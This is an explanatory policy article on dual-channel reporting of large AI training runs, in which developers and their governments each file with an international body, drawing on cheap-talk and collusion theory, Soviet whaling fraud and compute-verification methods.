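# Dual-channel reporting of AI training runs by developers and states

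## What is dual-channel reporting, and how does it differ from existing proposals?

Dual-channel reporting is a rule under which a developer, usually a company, and the government with jurisdiction over it each report the same piece of AI development to an international body. Staff at the body compare the two reports and ask about any differences. The idea is part of a wider discussion of how countries could trust an agreement on advanced AI when none of them can easily see what happens inside another's data centres. No such scheme exists for AI as of December 2026. Much of the practical evidence comes from oil and mining, where companies and governments have both reported the same payments.

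An invented case shows the mechanics. Suppose a developer trains a large model from 1 March to 8 June 2027, a hundred days, on 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip built for AI work). Its government has signed an agreement under which both of them must report any run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At the end of the year the international body holds these entries:

| | Developer's report | Government's report |
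|---|---|---|
| Spring run: dates | 1 March to 8 June | 1 March to 8 June |
| Spring run: hardware | 100,000 H100s at one site | 100,000 H100s at the same site |
| Spring run: total operations | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| July run: total operations | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | no entry |

The dates and hardware match, but the totals for the spring run differ by a factor of two. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), the whole cluster could have performed at most about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer's total implies that the chips averaged 40% of that maximum, and the government's total implies 20%. Either could be true, so the body has to ask whether at least one figure is wrong or the two parties counted different things. It also has to ask about the July run, which the government either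 did not know about or left out on purpose.

Neither report alone would have given the body a reason to ask questions. The government's contained one plausible total and no sign of a July run, while the developer's contained two plausible totals. Comparing the reports does give the body a reason, but only if the government did not simply copy the developer's numbers.

The terms in this example need precise definitions because a treaty's obligations would depend on them. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This definition covers the long first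 stage of training as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer could not exclude the later stages by renaming them.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and total FLOP measures the size of a run. Chips can work at different levels of numerical precision, so two honest parties could easily file different totals unless they agree on a counting rule. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

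The reporting threshold is the size above which a run must be reported, 10²⁶ FLOP in the example. The firm filing is the developer's report to the international body, and the state filing is the government's report to the same body. A discrepancy is a difference between the two filings that exceeds an agreed tolerance, or a run that appears in only one of them.

### What a filing could contain

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) has the most detailed list of what a report could contain, though it addresses a different problem. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training, and to share with trusted actors, such as their home governments, whatever was too sensitive to publish. To show what that promise could mean in practice, the paper proposes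 eight kinds of information that a company could share before a training run begins. An international body could ask for the same information.

| Field | What a developer may fear from disclosure |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Competitors learn when the model will come out and adjust their own plans |
| Expected total FLOP | Competitors infer the model's capability and cost |
| Training data, for instance whether it includes biological sequences | Loss of an advantage over rivals; evidence for copyright lawsuits |
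| Expected capability, and whether it approaches a risk threshold | Competitors infer performance and cost |
| Location, owner, energy source and total computing power of the cluster | Competitors infer cost; attackers learn where to aim |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Hints about weak points in security |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | The same, in more detail |
| Who will test the model, and with what time and resources | Very little, since companies publish much of this after training |

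Most of the fears are about publication. A filing that only the international body's staff could read would avoid some of them if developers trusted those staff to keep it confidential, but that is a lot to assume when rival governments help to run the body. Belfield thinks the paperwork would be light for companies, because they already have all of this information when they plan a run. Governments mostly don't have it. A ministry might know a large cluster's location and power supply from permits and grid connections, but it would normally have to ask the developer what the training data contain.

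Several of the fields can also be checked against each other. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. Belfield argues that if the dates, total FLOP, dataset size and expected capability a company files are consistent, others can have more confidence in each of them. Any inconsistency would be a reason to investigate.

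This test needs only one filing, and it catches careless errors and lies about a single field. It would miss a developer that scaled down all four figures in proportion or never reported the run. Catching either requires information from someone other than the developer, which is the basic argument for a second filing.

The figures in Belfield's list are forecasts, which limits their use for comparison because developers often extend large runs, restart them or stop them early. Two filings made before a run could match and both be wrong about what happened, so a dual-channel scheme would probably need a closing report from each party with the actual dates and total.

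### Reports from the state alone

Treaties bind states, so the obvious design is to make states do the reporting. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the fullest version of this for AI. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until they can do so safely, and reporting is one of the means.

Article IV of the draft divides training runs by size. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report a run before it starts, whether the state itself or an entity in its jurisdiction will carry it out. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. These thresholds are low. By the draft's estimate, sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the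 10²⁴ ceiling.

The state must send a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, a report containing all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of total FLOP, which is far more than Belfield's list. The body's staff can examine the material under supervision and can refuse the run if the state does not give them enough access. Inspectors from the United States and China who are physically present at the facility must then approve the run in writing. During the run, the body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause. A state that discovers an unreported run on its territory must report and halt it.

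The developer files nothing with the international body. It supplies the code and the data, but the state is responsible for them. If a government hid a run, the international body would have no second report to compare with the government's.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to be honest unprompted, so they rely on physical evidence to expose false reports. Under their proposal, states must move every cluster larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s into declared facilities and update a register of the chips at least every 90 days. Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies provide further checks. If all of that worked, a separate filing from the firm would add little. But they say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and inspections on that scale would take time to set up. A second filing looks most useful in a weaker agreement, or in the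 early years of a strong one, when the international body has little evidence besides written reports.

### Reports from companies alone

A mild form of the opposite design already operates. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework for companies to report how they follow the code. Companies send their reports directly to the OECD, which publishes them. Governments designed the process but do not file reports on their own companies.

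*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round of reporting. The framework has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management. By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 submissions, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from China, which is a serious gap if the reports are meant to reassure rival powers about each other.

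The submissions, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with material on particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Several marked multiple questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues attribute this variation to the OECD's deliberate choice to set no page limit or fixed format, so that very different organisations could take part. They consider this flexibility both a strength and an obstacle, and their recommendations include better verification of what companies write.

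A more basic problem for an AI treaty is that the Hiroshima framework covers how an organisation manages risk and does not collect a list of training runs with dates and totals. A government would therefore have nothing to match its own records against. The framework shows that companies will file directly with an intergovernmental organisation, at least when filing is voluntary and makes them look good. It is weak evidence about whether they would file numbers that could get them into trouble.

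A stricter firm-only scheme could fix the format by requiring the eight fields above, in standard units, from every developer over a threshold. But a developer might still understate its runs, and the body would have no other account to check the filing against. An international organisation also cannot normally compel a private company. It needs the company's government to pass a law, which involves the government even if it files no report itself.

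### Both filings

A dual-channel agreement would require each state to report the large training runs in its jurisdiction to an international body, and to pass a law requiring developers to report the same runs directly to that body. If developers instead filed with a ministry that forwarded their reports, the body would have only one channel, because all its information would come through the state.

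Under most existing ideas for international oversight, information about a developer's training runs reaches other countries through the developer's own government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a path on which companies first notify their own governments of planned runs, and government AI safety institutes then share these notices with each other. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would later grow out of this cooperation. The information at each step originates with the developer, and a government that wanted to protect the developer could withhold it.

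The same paper comes closest to proposing a cross-check. In its fourth phase, the agency would compare what companies publish with domestic regulation and with the findings of independent auditors. Belfield suggests asking, for instance, whether a company that has released a model had notified the government concerned. Checking public releases against government records in this way could expose a training run that the developer had failed to report. But the check comes after the release, and it would miss models that a company keeps for its own use. It also does not give the agency two accounts of the same run to compare line by line.

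Belfield contrasts this agency with an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions, roughly as international aviation and shipping bodies do. The agency would look at firms and their facilities, a difference Belfield describes as one of degree. The difference still affects who should report, because an organisation that certifies jurisdictions mainly needs reports from states, while one that monitors projects has more reason to ask for the developer's own account.

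Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier AI development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. Such limits still require a decision about who reports to whom. The Scher draft assigns reporting to the state, the Hiroshima framework assigns it to the company, and Belfield's agency starts from notices to home governments and adds its own monitoring. None of the three requires both a firm and a state to file reports on the same run, so none specifies how large a discrepancy is acceptable or what happens when the two reports disagree. Nobody in this group has yet worked out the dual design, and any detailed account of it has to borrow from other industries.

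### Where things stand in December 2026

The reporting duties now in force are domestic or regional. Belfield notes that Annexes IV and XI of the EU's 2024 AI Act require companies to provide information similar to the eight fields. As adopted, the Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the training of a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. This is probably the closest any current rule comes to making companies report to a body above the level of a single state.

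Rules in the United States are patchier. A 2023 executive order introduced reporting of large training runs to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in 2026 and places transparency and safety obligations on developers of the most advanced models, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution (2026). New York has passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the first half of 2026, when the law and policy journal Just Security described bills that had repeatedly stalled in committee. At the federal level, the White House and leading AI companies have instead made a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026) describes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation.

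A state filing requires a government that is willing to report to outsiders, as well as a domestic rule. Some governments are willing. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They also ask United Nations members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. Such a body could receive filings, though the call does not discuss this. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, an agreement would miss most of the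 runs it was meant to cover.

On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said that the leading countries must share information on emerging dangers (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Later that day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). It is hard to imagine the US government filing a report with an international body under that policy.

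American developers have been more open to oversight than their government. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight as Trump was rejecting it (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). On 9 November both companies, along with Microsoft and six others, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine heads of state or government. The signatories included the United Kingdom, France and Japan, which had not joined the September call, but the United States and China again did not sign.

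The signatories in Paris recognised the value of companies and governments sharing timely information with each other about serious incidents, and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did not commit to reporting training runs. However, both companies and governments accept responsibilities in the text, and its signatories include American companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the American government. Voluntary filings from American companies therefore look easier to obtain at the moment than a filing from their government. An international body that began with company filings would have no government account of American runs to compare them with.

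## When does comparing two filings expose a false one?

Comparing two filings exposes a false one only if the other filing differs from it. Suppose a developer carried out a run above the reporting threshold. The developer and the state can each include the run in their filing or leave it out, which gives four combinations.

| Firm filing | State filing | What the international body can conclude |
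|---|---|---|
| Includes the run | Includes the run | Nothing to query if the figures agree, whether or not they are true |
| Includes the run | Omits the run | The government did not know about the run, or knew and left it out |
| Omits the run | Includes the run | The developer hid the run, or thought that it did not have to report it |
| Omits the run | Omits the run | Nothing, because the body does not know that there was a run |

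The comparison cannot reveal a run that neither party reports. In the hypothetical case of the 100,000-chip cluster, the body learned of the July run only because the developer reported it. If the developer had also left it out, the body would have finished its review of July without asking any questions.

Matching entries can mislead too. Suppose the true total for the spring run was 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP but both parties filed 1.7 × 10²⁶. The body's staff would probably trust that figure more because two parties seemed to confirm it. A match is good evidence only if the parties arrived at their numbers separately.

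### A simple model

The chance that comparing the two filings exposes a hidden run depends on what the government knows and what it is willing to report. Every number below is illustrative, because there is no scheme from which to estimate the real values.

Suppose that a developer omits a run. A discrepancy appears only if the government reports the run, so the government must learn of it and must then decide to include it. Let k be the chance that the government learns of the run from its own sources, meaning anything other than the developer's account. Let s be the chance that it then stays silent. The chance of a discrepancy is

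D = k(1 − s)

With k = 0.6 and s = 0.5, D is 0.30. Out of a hundred hidden runs, the comparison would expose thirty. The government would never learn of another forty. It would know about the remaining thirty but leave them out of its filing. This is shielding, a government's knowing omission or understatement of a developer's activity.

If the government simply copies the developer's form, k and D are both zero, however honest the government is. Governments today are close to this position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary approach. All three relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

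D is also zero if the government knows about every run but never reports one that the developer hid. Better government monitoring therefore raises D only slightly if the government rarely reports the hidden runs it finds. Raising k from 0.6 to 0.9 increases D from 0.30 to 0.45 when s is 0.5, but only from 0.06 to 0.09 when s is 0.9.

If an independent source, such as a chip seller's records, also has a 0.4 chance of revealing the run to the body, the run stays hidden only when both the comparison (a 0.7 chance) and the independent source (0.6) fail to expose it. The chance of both failing is 0.42, so the total chance of exposure is 0.58.

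| Situation | Comparison alone | With an outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Government has its own sources and reports half of what it finds (k = 0.6, s = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Government copies the developer's form (k = 0) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Government knows everything and always shields (k = 1, s = 1) | 0 | 0.40 |

The state filing exposes thirty of every hundred hidden runs on its own, but only eighteen more when the outside source is already in use.

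The model probably overstates how often the comparison exposes a false filing, because it treats k and s as fixed when a developer can choose which runs to hide. Suppose a government would always protect runs with military uses and always report the rest, and half of all runs have military uses. The average value of s is then 0.5, so D is 0.30 under the model. But a developer that can predict which runs its government will protect will hide only the military ones, and the comparison will expose none of them.

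The value of k also depends on what the developer is hiding. A government could notice an undeclared cluster from building permits or a new grid connection. An extra run on a declared cluster is much harder to notice, since the building and its power supply look the same. A false total is even harder to catch, because the government needs its own estimate, and that estimate must be accurate enough to reveal the gap. Dual-channel reporting therefore looks better suited to finding hidden facilities than to correcting the size of known runs.

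### An honest firm and a silent state

The comparison works differently if the developer files honestly and the government hides something. A developer always knows about its own runs, so there is no equivalent of k. If the government leaves out a run that the developer has reported, the two filings are certain to differ.

The body would still not know what the discrepancy meant. If developers honestly reported a hundred runs, with k and s as before, and the government had not seen their forms, the government would file thirty of the runs. It would omit forty because it had not heard of them and thirty because it was shielding the developer. If the body treated all seventy missing state entries as concealment, it would be right about thirty of them (43%) and wrong about forty (57%).

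A government that has read the developer's filing can avoid a discrepancy by reporting the same run. If it wants to keep the run secret, it has to stop the developer from reporting it, and it has many ways to try, including secrecy laws and public contracts. If it succeeded eight times in ten, the developer's filing would expose only two hidden runs in ten. The developer's filing is therefore a strong check only on a government that cannot control what the developer files.

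### Two informants who want the same thing

Economists have studied a similar problem, called cheap talk, since the 1980s. In their models, informed experts advise a decision-maker who cannot check what they say. Lying carries no penalty in itself, and the experts care only about what the decision-maker does in response. They are biased, meaning they prefer a somewhat different decision from the one the decision-maker would make with full information. Here the experts are the developer and its government, and the decision-maker is the international body.

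Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a single expert withholds a substantial amount of information. A decision-maker who consults two experts in sequence still never learns the full truth, and if both experts lean in the same direction, the second adds nothing. Similarly, if a developer files a low total and the ministry reads it before filing, a ministry that also prefers a low total has no reason to correct it.

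The result depends on the order of the reports. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, proved that if two experts with biases in the same direction report simultaneously, the decision-maker can always learn the truth. The body could simply believe the higher of the two totals. Suppose the true figure is 3.4 × 10²⁶ and both parties want the body to believe a lower one. If the developer expects the government to file 3.4 × 10²⁶, it gains nothing by filing 1.7 × 10²⁶, because the body will use the higher number. The same is true for the government if it expects the developer to file the true figure, so honest reporting by both is a stable outcome.

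This supports making the parties file at the same time, but the argument is fragile. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) identifies two ways it can fail. The first is that either party might occasionally file a wrong number by accident. The higher figure could then be the mistaken one, so a sensible body would no longer rely on it completely, and at least one party would gain by shading its figure. The paper shows that truthful reporting on a single quantity fails even when the chance of error is arbitrarily small.

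The other problem is that the developer and the government can talk before they file. If they agree to file 1.7, neither has anything to gain by breaking the agreement, and the body will believe the two matching filings. This objection seems the more serious of the two for AI, because a large developer and its government talk to each other all the time.

Battaglini was more optimistic about reports that cover several subjects at once. The paper's opening example is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmental groups supplied information about health, and the car industry supplied information about jobs. Each side was biased about a different subject, and a good deal of information reached the House.

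The formal model has two experts and two quantities. In the simplest case, each expert shares the decision-maker's preferences on a different quantity and is biased on the other. The decision-maker believes each expert only about the quantity on which their interests agree, so neither expert can gain by lying. Battaglini (2002) proved that this works for almost any pair of biases, however large, as long as they do not lie along the same line.

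A filing on a training run has several fields, so the body might be able to take each field from the party with less reason to misstate it. A developer may want to understate total FLOP to mislead competitors but not mind disclosing where the cluster is. A government may worry about attacks on the site but not mind if rivals learn how much compute the run used. The body could then take the total from the state's filing and the location from the developer's. This only works if the government knows the total from a source other than the developer. It also fails if both parties mainly want to hide the run's existence, because they are then biased in the same direction.

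Physical limits can also show that two filings conflict without showing which is false. Ambrus and Takahashi examined cases in which some combinations of reports are impossible. In their example, two analysts advise on a fixed public budget, and their recommendations for education and the military add up to more than the budget. The decision-maker can't tell whom to believe. The same could happen if the government reported that the spring run lasted thirty days and the developer reported 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because a hundred thousand H100s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

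In a limited range of this kind, Ambrus and Takahashi found that experts with large, dissimilar biases cannot be relied on to reveal everything. They also found that full honesty becomes impossible in many cases, even with small biases, if the decision-maker must draw similar conclusions from two reports that almost match and two that match exactly.

### How well the assumptions fit

These models assume that both experts know the truth. A developer knows the truth about its own runs, but a government often doesn't. In the detection model, the government's ignorance seems to be a large part of the problem. The models also assume that nobody can check a report or punish a false one. An AI agreement could do better, since inspectors might later examine the records and the treaty could penalize lies.

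Another assumption is that the decision-maker cannot commit in advance to a response. Battaglini pointed out that honesty would be much easier to obtain if the decision-maker could promise to respond to conflicting reports in a way that everyone would dislike. However, the decision-maker would not want to carry out the promise afterwards. A treaty could supply that commitment, for instance by making an inspection automatic after a large discrepancy, but it would not help if the parties had agreed to make their filings match.

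The body comparing the filings must also know roughly what the developer and the government each want. It might guess that the developer wants to hide costs and the government wants to hide military work. But a government's attitude to a company can change with an election or a security crisis, and outsiders may not notice for some time.

The assumption that each expert decides alone fits developers and states worst. Battaglini showed that the arrangement with two subjects can survive experts talking before they report, because neither could trust the other to stick to a shared lie. But a government doesn't have to rely on trust, because it can reward the developer for going along with the lie and punish it for refusing.

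### Side deals between supervisor and supervised

Tirole (1985) models this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. A principal, such as a factory owner, employs a worker and a supervisor who watches the worker on the owner's behalf. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, the owner can easily get honest reports by paying the supervisor a wage that does not depend on the report. The supervisor then has no reason to lie.

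Hidden payments change this. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample. The owner wants to pay the worker less when the sample contains many faulty parts. But the worker and the supervisor are both better off if the supervisor reports few faults and they share the gain. The owner therefore learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

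Tirole was clear that this is an extreme case. If the owner can observe a result that depends on the quality of the work, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives the supervisor a reason to be strict. An international body could try something similar by holding a government responsible for any hidden run discovered in its jurisdiction, whether or not the government had known about it.

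In the AI case, the body is the principal, the government is the supervisor and the developer is the agent. Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take a form other than money. Between a government and a developer, they could include permits, public contracts or diplomatic support. Long relationships also help such deals survive, which Tirole thought might explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A government and its leading developers have a long relationship, and the body cannot use rotation to end it.

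A government is a worse supervisor than the one in Tirole's model in two respects. It does not work for the international body, which therefore cannot set its wage or dismiss it. It may also want the developer's hidden run to succeed for its own reasons, whereas Tirole's supervisor cares only about income. The developer's own filing, which has no counterpart in the model, does not help once the developer and the government have made a deal, because the developer will file whatever they agreed.

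Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In the AI case, a government that made such a deal would avoid finding anything, so it would have no findings to suppress. In the detection model, this lowers k and leaves s unchanged. The deal would be very hard to prove, because a ministry that avoids looking files the same incomplete report as one that lacks staff.

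### Soviet whaling

Soviet whaling came close to the extreme case in which a state knows everything and always stays silent. A 1946 convention required whalers to submit accurate catch data, which the International Whaling Commission needed to set and enforce limits. The Soviet Union signed the convention, but from 1948 it ran a secret campaign of illegal whaling for about three decades. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* reconstructs the campaign from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists.

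The article estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third. Its table adds up to slightly less, 532,513 killed and 177,130 unreported, but the difference is too small to matter for the argument. It comes from the North Pacific, where the table lists 194,177 whales killed. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* gives 195,783, which includes an estimate for sperm whales in years without true records. That figure plus the Antarctic catch of 338,336 is exactly 534,119.

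The national totals understate how much the fleets falsified. In the Antarctic they reported 2,710 humpback whales and killed 48,721, but they also reported about 8,000 more fin whales than they caught. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* attributes some over-reporting in that ocean to attempts to camouflage illegal catches, though Ivashchenko and Clapham consider the reasons not entirely clear. The fleets hid about 190,000 whales of the species they under-reported in each ocean, some 13,000 more than the net figure. An overstated training run could likewise offset a hidden one in annual totals of FLOP, so an international body needs to match filings run by run.

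The state owned the fleets, and its planners set production targets without regard to the number of whales left. Crews who met the targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salaries. State inspectors travelled with the fleets and knew about the illegal catches. Their 1966 report on the fleet *Dalniy Vostok* recorded that it broke the whaling rules in catching 4,391 of its 6,006 whales (73%).

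The inspectors sometimes objected. In 1968 they tried to stop the same fleet from hunting undersized sperm whales, but Moscow told them by telegram to work with the captains to meet the target. Later that season two more telegrams arrived together. One called the illegal catches unacceptable, and the other proposed adding 12,000 tons to the fleet's target. The captains held back for a while and caught nothing for three days, but the ministry eventually instructed the inspectors to make sure the fleet met its plan.

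The Commission did not receive separate filings from the fleets and the government, so this was not a test of dual-channel reporting. But a second filing probably would not have helped, since the same ministry would have controlled both. The comparison with AI works well for training runs by a defence ministry or a state laboratory, where the developer is part of the government. Private companies are less comparable because they have their own lawyers, investors and foreign customers, and sometimes oppose their governments in public.

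Other countries had evidence that the Soviet data were false. Humpback populations near Australia and New Zealand collapsed in the early 1960s, and shore stations there closed for lack of whales. Scientists had fired numbered tags into two humpbacks, and Soviet fleets returned the tags as coming from a sperm whale and a fin whale. A committee of three scientists assessing the stocks found the Soviet figures on catch per unit of effort so odd that it left most of them out of its analysis. The Soviet Union was also running four Antarctic fleets to catch a quota that two could have filled.

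None of this led to a formal accusation at the Commission. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that some members feared the Soviet Union would leave, and that the convention had a procedure for countries to report their own violations but none for reporting anyone else's. The full scale became public only in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI body would need an explicit right to receive evidence from people other than the two filers, and someone with a duty to follow it up.

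Soviet whalers seem to have feared independent observers. A secret report from 1961 noted that about 60% of the whales killed by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic were taken illegally, and that the fleets would lose all of these if international inspectors came on board. Norway first proposed observers in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed them until 1972. Large-scale illegal catches then stopped, although some falsification continued for a few more years. Soviet and Japanese fleets carried each other's observers, and Japanese observers knew about at least some of the later illegal catches. Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet Union at the time.

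### Keeping the two filings independent

The theory and the whaling case both suggest that a second filing is valuable only if its author has separate evidence and cannot easily adjust the filing to match the first. The people who design the rules can control some of this.

The state filing should draw on records that the developer did not write, such as building permits, grid connections, customs data and electricity meter readings. Sensible AI regulation makes this harder. Rules such as those in the EU's AI Act start with a notice from the developer, so a government with such rules will have the developer's numbers before it files anything.

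The agreement could require the government to name the source of each figure and mark those that came from the developer. The body would then count only figures from other sources as confirmation. Governments should also be able to answer "unknown". A state filing that confirms the location and dates of a run but marks the total "unknown" is more useful than one that copies the developer's total, because the body can see how much the government has checked. A government could still lie about its sources, but it would have to invent a meter reading or a customs record, which inspectors could ask to see.

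Both parties should also file by the same deadline, and neither should see the other's filing before then. The cheap-talk models support this rule, since a second informant with the same bias adds nothing if it reports after reading the first report. Each party could submit an encrypted file and release the key only after the deadline, so that even a leak from the body's staff would not help the other party match it. The body should permanently keep the original version of each filing so that a government cannot remove a discrepancy by quietly amending its entry.

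Sealing the filings prevents copying, but a developer and a ministry can still agree on a number beforehand. Sealing may also cause more innocent mismatches, because the parties cannot resolve differences in counting before they file. They would need to agree on definitions in advance without exchanging figures. Sealed filing is cheap and probably worth having, but if a government is determined to shield a developer, the body needs evidence from another source.

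### Evidence from outside both parties

Chip records are the most promising source for finding undeclared computing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking AI chips through their supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The body could use sales records to work out how many chips a developer has and compare that number with the hardware in both filings.

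Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a way to check what chips did, which their location alone does not reveal. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and uses it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. In the invented case, the cluster has 36.5 million chip-days in a year and the spring run used 10 million. At the same 40% of maximum speed, the July run would have taken about 44 days, or 4.4 million chip-days. To hide it, the developer would have to misreport 12% of the cluster's chip-days for the year. The register is difficult to check. One method is to repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust, but Scher and Thiergart think such a facility would be hard to achieve.

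Ansari notes that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record chip-hours, hardware types and network use for billing, and rates these records as usable now. They do not cover developers that run their own hardware, and a customer can split a run between several providers. Identity checks on large customers would help detect splitting only if the providers shared information. Cloud records may also not be independent of the developer's filing. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so both would come from the same company.

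Electricity use at this scale is hard to hide from a grid operator. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A hundred thousand H100s at their rated 700 watts would use about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours a day before cooling, more than 450 times as much. But power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such a test would raise a false alarm. In July, the developer could say that the cluster was answering users' questions.

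Software that classifies a cluster's work from its power and network patterns might close this gap. Ansari reports 95% accuracy on one dataset in identifying AI training, but nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a developer that tries to disguise its work. Counters built into the chips could eventually be more precise. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

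Verification that relies on people is available sooner than verification that relies on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and developers will probably be able to get around these until the technology improves. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

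Whistleblowing is harder when the government is shielding the developer, because the employee would be defying the state as well as an employer. Domestic legal protection would do little to help, so the body would need to offer a confidential channel and perhaps a way out of the country. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the home government's cooperation, but they may refuse to show it to the body, and other countries may not believe them.

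An outside source also has to be independent of what the government already knows. The model's combined figure of 0.58 assumes that the outside source and the government succeed or fail independently. If both rely on the same electricity meters, they will tend to find and miss the same runs. In the worst case, the outside source reveals every run that the comparison would have exposed, and the total falls to 0.40. If the two always found different runs, the total would rise to 0.70. The body should therefore look for a different kind of evidence from the government's, such as foreign chip sales where the government relies on power data.

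## Why would a government shield its own AI developers?

A state filing can be wrong because the government does not know about a run, because it knows and stays silent, or because it took its figures from the developer. Only deliberate silence is shielding. The international body may receive the same wrong filing in each case, but the remedies differ. A ministry that does not know about a run needs staff, meter readings and the legal power to ask questions, while a ministry that copies the developer's form needs its own sources. Neither remedy helps when a government knows about a run and chooses not to report it.

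One missing entry, such as the July run in the invented case, does not show why a government left it out, but a long series of filings might. An ignorant government should mostly miss runs that are hard to see, whichever company carried them out. A government that copies the developer's report will repeat its errors exactly. A government that shields its developers will leave out the runs it most wants to hide, including some that its own grid operator could hardly have missed. But such a pattern would take several years to emerge in a country with ten reportable runs a year, and a government that deliberately avoided looking would still seem ignorant.

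### What a government gains from silence

The most obvious motive is economic. An honest filing could lead to an inspection, a delay or a ban, and the government may then lose investment, jobs and tax revenue. The government has more reason to worry when the developer could train its next model in another country. It also has more reason to worry when one company makes up most of the national AI industry, because a single filing then puts the whole industry at risk.

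Military advantage is a stronger motive in some countries. If an agreement limits the size of training runs, each government does best when its rivals obey the limit and its own developers do not. A government that conceals a developer's violation is hiding its own advantage as well as the company's. It may be the developer's customer and may have asked for the run.

A government that fears theft or sabotage might omit even a legal run from its filing to avoid telling the body's staff where the cluster is. Better confidentiality rules could remove this motive, but they would not deter a government that wants to exceed a limit.

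Officials may also want to avoid blame. Suppose a ministry learns in November that a developer carried out an unreported run in July. An honest filing would show that the ministry missed it for four months. The government as a whole might prefer to report the run, but doing so would embarrass the officials who prepare the filing.

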